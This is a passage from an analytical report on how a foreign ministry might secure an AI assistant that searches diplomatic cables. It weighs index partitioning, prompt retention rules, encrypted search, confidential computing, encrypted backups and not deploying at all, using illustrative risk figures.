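Separate indexes also need more storage, because some cables concern several desks. If 80% of cables belong to one desk and 20% belong to three, the ministry stores 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 copies of each cable on average. Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025), in *HoneyBee*, tested a mixed arrangement that also used 1.4 times the storage of a single index. It searched up to six times faster than a single index with a filter. Giving every role its own index took 27 times the storage, so a ministry with many overlapping roles shouldn't create an index for each.

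A single index is slow for officers who can read only a little of it. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, describe this with an inflation factor,

λ = chunks in the index / chunks the user may read,

rounded up to a whole number. For an officer who may read a twelfth of the index, λ is 12. A search that would normally consider 100 candidates must consider 1,200 to find as many permitted ones. Han and colleagues found that separate partitions suit narrow access, while a single filtered index is cheaper for people who can read most of the collection.

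Both research groups designed their partitions for speed and allow text for different roles to mix within a single partition. A ministry that wants partitions to confine an intruder would have to forbid this mixing and give each partition its own keys.

### How long to keep prompts

Deleting prompts after 90 days removes 92% of the log but lowers the total by only 0.12, because the supplier's administrator can still read the cables and the last 90 days contain half the log's value. If the older prompts named confidential sources and were worth 60 points instead of 6, deleting them would lower the total by 1.2. The ministry should therefore review a sample of its old prompts before deciding how much deletion matters.

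Keeping logs for only a short time can hamper investigations. If the ministry discovers an intrusion 200 days after it began, a 90-day log no longer covers the first 110 days. Security staff also use such records to investigate matters other than hacking. According to the Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025), the Air Force's assistant NIPRGPT logged and audited all interactions, and its users had to consent to monitoring for counterintelligence investigations.

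One compromise is to delete the text after 90 days but keep a shorter security record for three years. For each prompt, it would list the user, the time and the reference numbers of the retrieved documents. An investigator could see that someone had retrieved 40 cables about confidential sources, but not what the person had asked. The record would still help a foreign intelligence service map who works on what, so it belongs in a separate system that the assistant's administrators can't read.

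The ministry must also be able to stop deleting the prompts of people under investigation. If it preserved three years of prompts for 60 officers, it would keep about 317,000 more prompts than under the 90-day rule, an increase of 11%.

### What archives authorities say about prompts

Records law may allow a ministry to delete most of its prompt logs. The National Archives of Australia advised agencies in September 2026 that they can usually destroy prompt logs, which are generally of low value. It wants agencies to weigh the convenience of keeping old conversations against the "risk of harm if logs are compromised", and warns that some common assistants keep logs permanently unless someone changes the settings.

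Its advice applies only if staff have enough time to move important material into a proper records system and the agency can suspend deletion for inquiries, legal proceedings and requests for information. Agencies must also keep outputs that contribute to significant decisions or provide evidence of sensitive activities, along with any prompts needed to explain them.

A foreign ministry does more sensitive work than most agencies, so it will probably have to keep more of its prompts as records. If 2% qualified, the ministry would move about 230,000 prompts a year into its records system, including many of those a foreign intelligence service most wants. The ministry should add the records system to its threat model and keep these prompts out of the assistant's index.

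In the US, whether AI material counts as a federal record depends on how officials use it. The National Archives and Records Administration's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) says that using an AI platform doesn't in itself create a record. A prompt probably becomes one if an agency saves it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official business. Questions that an employee keeps only as a personal reminder probably don't count.

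Even when a prompt is a record, the agency may not have to keep it for long. An approved schedule lets agencies destroy "transitory" records, those needed for less than 180 days, as soon as they are no longer needed. But if investigators capture a log of someone's AI use as evidence, the log becomes a record that the agency can't simply let expire.

Some authorities are stricter. King County, in the US state of Washington, treats both prompts and results about county business as public records, which must be kept for a period that depends on their content and function. Even there, a single rule for all prompts would be wrong. The New Zealand Government likewise says that using AI doesn't change what counts as a public record.

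Keeping prompts also creates work. Britain's freedom of information regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that stored conversations are subject to requests. If a request covers them, the authority must search the AI tool. A ministry with 34.6 million prompts would have far more to search than one with 2.8 million.

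These positions make it defensible to delete routine prompts after 90 days in Australia and the United States, as long as staff save the important ones first. A busy officer may forget, so the ministry could have the assistant ask whether to save a conversation whenever an officer copies its answer into a formal document.

### Encrypted search

A database normally has to decrypt embeddings before it can compare them, which lets an administrator copy them. Homomorphic encryption avoids this by letting a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, but it is slow. In tests described in *GoldenRetriever* (2026), a search took 1,052 seconds, compared with 16,580 for an older encrypted method.

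The ministry's staff write 48,000 prompts on a working day. At 1,052 seconds each, the searches would occupy more than 580 machines around the clock, and officers would wait over 17 minutes for each one. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* also identifies speed as a serious obstacle for large, heavily used collections.

*Spruce* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes a faster method that splits the index between two cloud providers. To split a secret bit, the ministry gives one provider a random bit and the other that random bit combined with the secret. If the secret is 1 and the random bit is 0, the first provider gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each share looks random on its own, but the secret can be recovered from the two together.

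A search has three steps:

1. The officer's computer turns the question into a code of 128 bits and sends a share to each provider. The two servers work together to count how many bits differ between the question's code and each document's code. They reveal only which documents are close enough.
2. The officer's computer collects both shares of those documents' full embeddings and ranks them exactly. In the tests, the typical number of candidates was between 382 and 1,952.
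3. The computer fetches the best documents in a way that doesn't show either server which ones it chose, and decrypts them.

Comparing short codes makes this practical. A simple encrypted comparison of full embeddings took about 9.4 minutes and 88 gigabytes of traffic per search of a million documents. With Spruce, searches took 0.21 seconds for 383,000 documents and 2.97 seconds for 5.42 million. Search quality scores were 95–98% of the usual level.

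Search time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the collection, so searching the ministry's 4.4 million chunks would take about 2.4 seconds. Traffic between the providers could be a bigger problem. Each search would transfer about 380 megabytes, so five searches a second would require about 15 gigabits a second, more than the 10-gigabit connection in the test could carry. With twelve indexes, an officer's search of one desk would transfer only about 31 megabytes and take about 0.2 seconds.

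Hua and Xiao assume that the two providers follow the procedure and don't pool their shares. Each provider can see which documents tend to appear together as candidates. In the table, a 2% chance of betrayal at each provider gives a risk of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% for the cables. The supplier's risk is still 0.25, because the model needs readable text and the administrator of its server could collect the prompts.

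### Confidential computing

Confidential computing also protects text while the model is processing it. The processor encrypts its memory with keys that the administrator doesn't have. It produces a signed description of the software it has loaded, so before sending a prompt, the ministry can check that nobody has altered the software.

The slowdown from confidential computing depends heavily on the equipment and settings. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two small models on an older graphics processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested newer processors. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, so a ministry should repeat their tests. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured the search half of a RAG system,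 including its document database, on ordinary processors.

| Test | Cost of confidential computing |
|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, H100 | Waits 21–28% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid, well-configured B200s | About 1–3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid, standard software settings | A penalty of 30–40% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference*, document search | 6–7% slower |

Wang and colleagues also write that output "drops by" 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divided the difference by the lower output figure. The actual drops were 15% and 17.5%. Their percentages measure the extra capacity an operator needs to serve the same number of users, which is more useful to a buyer.

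Confidential mode seems affordable for the ministry. Its 48,000 daily prompts average 1.7 a second over eight hours. One H100 running the larger model in Wang and colleagues' test handled at most 1.01 requests a second normally and 0.84 in confidential mode. Assuming a peak of five prompts a second, the ministry would need six H100s instead of five. A larger model would need more with or without confidential mode.

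None of these studies shows that the protection would stop a foreign intelligence service. Asad and Grunseid exclude that question, and Wang and colleagues ran their test with one security feature, Secure Boot, turned off. *Confidential LLM Inference* points out that the H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, a gap that the newer generation closes. The example therefore reduces the administrator's chance of success only from 2% to 0.5%.

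Confidential computing does not protect against a hostile email or a stolen login, because the system decrypts text for anyone who appears to be a legitimate user.

### Encrypted backups

More than half the benefit in the confidential computing row comes from encrypting the backups, which the ministry could do separately. A thief would then also need the key, so in this example the chance of a useful theft falls from 3% to 0.3%. The ministry must store the key apart from the backups and encrypt the embeddings too, since an attacker can often recover text from them.

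In *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhou, Feng and Yang (2025) encrypt each chunk and its embedding before storing them. Their simpler method took 1.6 seconds in total for one chunk and 2.3 seconds for ten. Almost all of that time went to encryption and filing, which happen when a document arrives. Decrypting ten chunks took about 0.003 seconds.

The system has to decrypt a collection before it can search it. At the tested speed, decrypting the ministry's whole index would take about 17 minutes, and decrypting one desk's would take 85 seconds. It would make sense to decrypt the index once, when the system starts, and keep it in protected memory.

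Zhou and colleagues assume in their proofs that the attacker sees only stored data, which fits an attacker who has copied a backup well. They also report that no attack made by asking the system questions succeeded, but in those tests the attacker could not search the private collection at all, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform against someone with a stolen login. They concede that strict separation between users conflicts with shared search, so the ministry would probably use one key for each desk.

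### Refusing to deploy

The ministry could avoid all four routes by having no assistant. The usual objection is that staff would then use public chatbots, as officials already do. New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's science and technology minister, through a freedom of information request. johansen.se's *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts* reports that Kyle asked for a draft speech, explanations of policy and suggestions for podcasts to appear on.

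The US cyber security official who put contracting documents into ChatGPT worked for a department that already had its own chatbot. The case therefore doesn't show that refusing to deploy an assistant causes staff to use public ones, or that deploying one prevents it.

Suppose that without an assistant, 30% of the ministry's staff each put five work prompts a week into public tools. That is 432,000 prompts a year that the ministry can't search, delete or monitor. This would be a serious leak, but it wouldn't give the providers the cable archive. Refusing to deploy an assistant could easily be safer than the starting design, so the case for a full assistant has to rest mainly on the time it saves.

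As a middle option, the ministry could use an assistant with no index or connectors, which works only on text that officers paste in. It would offer much of what attracts staff to public chatbots. With 90-day retention and the original 2% risk from the supplier's administrator, its log would add only 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 to the expected loss. Stolen logins and hostile documents would add smaller risks.

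### Choosing a design

If the ministry does want cable search, it should start with encrypted backups and 90-day retention, which cost little. Confidential computing should come next, and web access should be confined to the separate assistant. These changes cut the total from 1.77 to 0.60. Splitting the index into twelve would then lower it by only another 0.15, mostly by limiting the damage from faulty labels.

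With a single index, the chance of every cable being exposed would still be almost 1% a year, or about 8% over ten years. The ministry could reduce the harm by putting cables about confidential sources and live negotiations in a small separate index. If these made up 2% of the cables but half of the total value, exposure of the main index would mean a loss of 9.3 points instead of 18.6. Officers could still search the other 98% across desks.

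These results depend on invented probabilities. If a supplier's administrator had a 0.5% chance of success in the starting design, and confidential computing again cut that chance to a quarter of its value, the saving on that route would be 0.11 instead of 0.46. The ministry should therefore find out how its supplier controls administrators before it pays for special hardware.

Stolen logins account for two-thirds of the remaining risk, which totals 0.60. Physical security keys might cut the chance of a stolen login from 20% to 5%. That would reduce the total risk by 0.30, twice as much as splitting the index.
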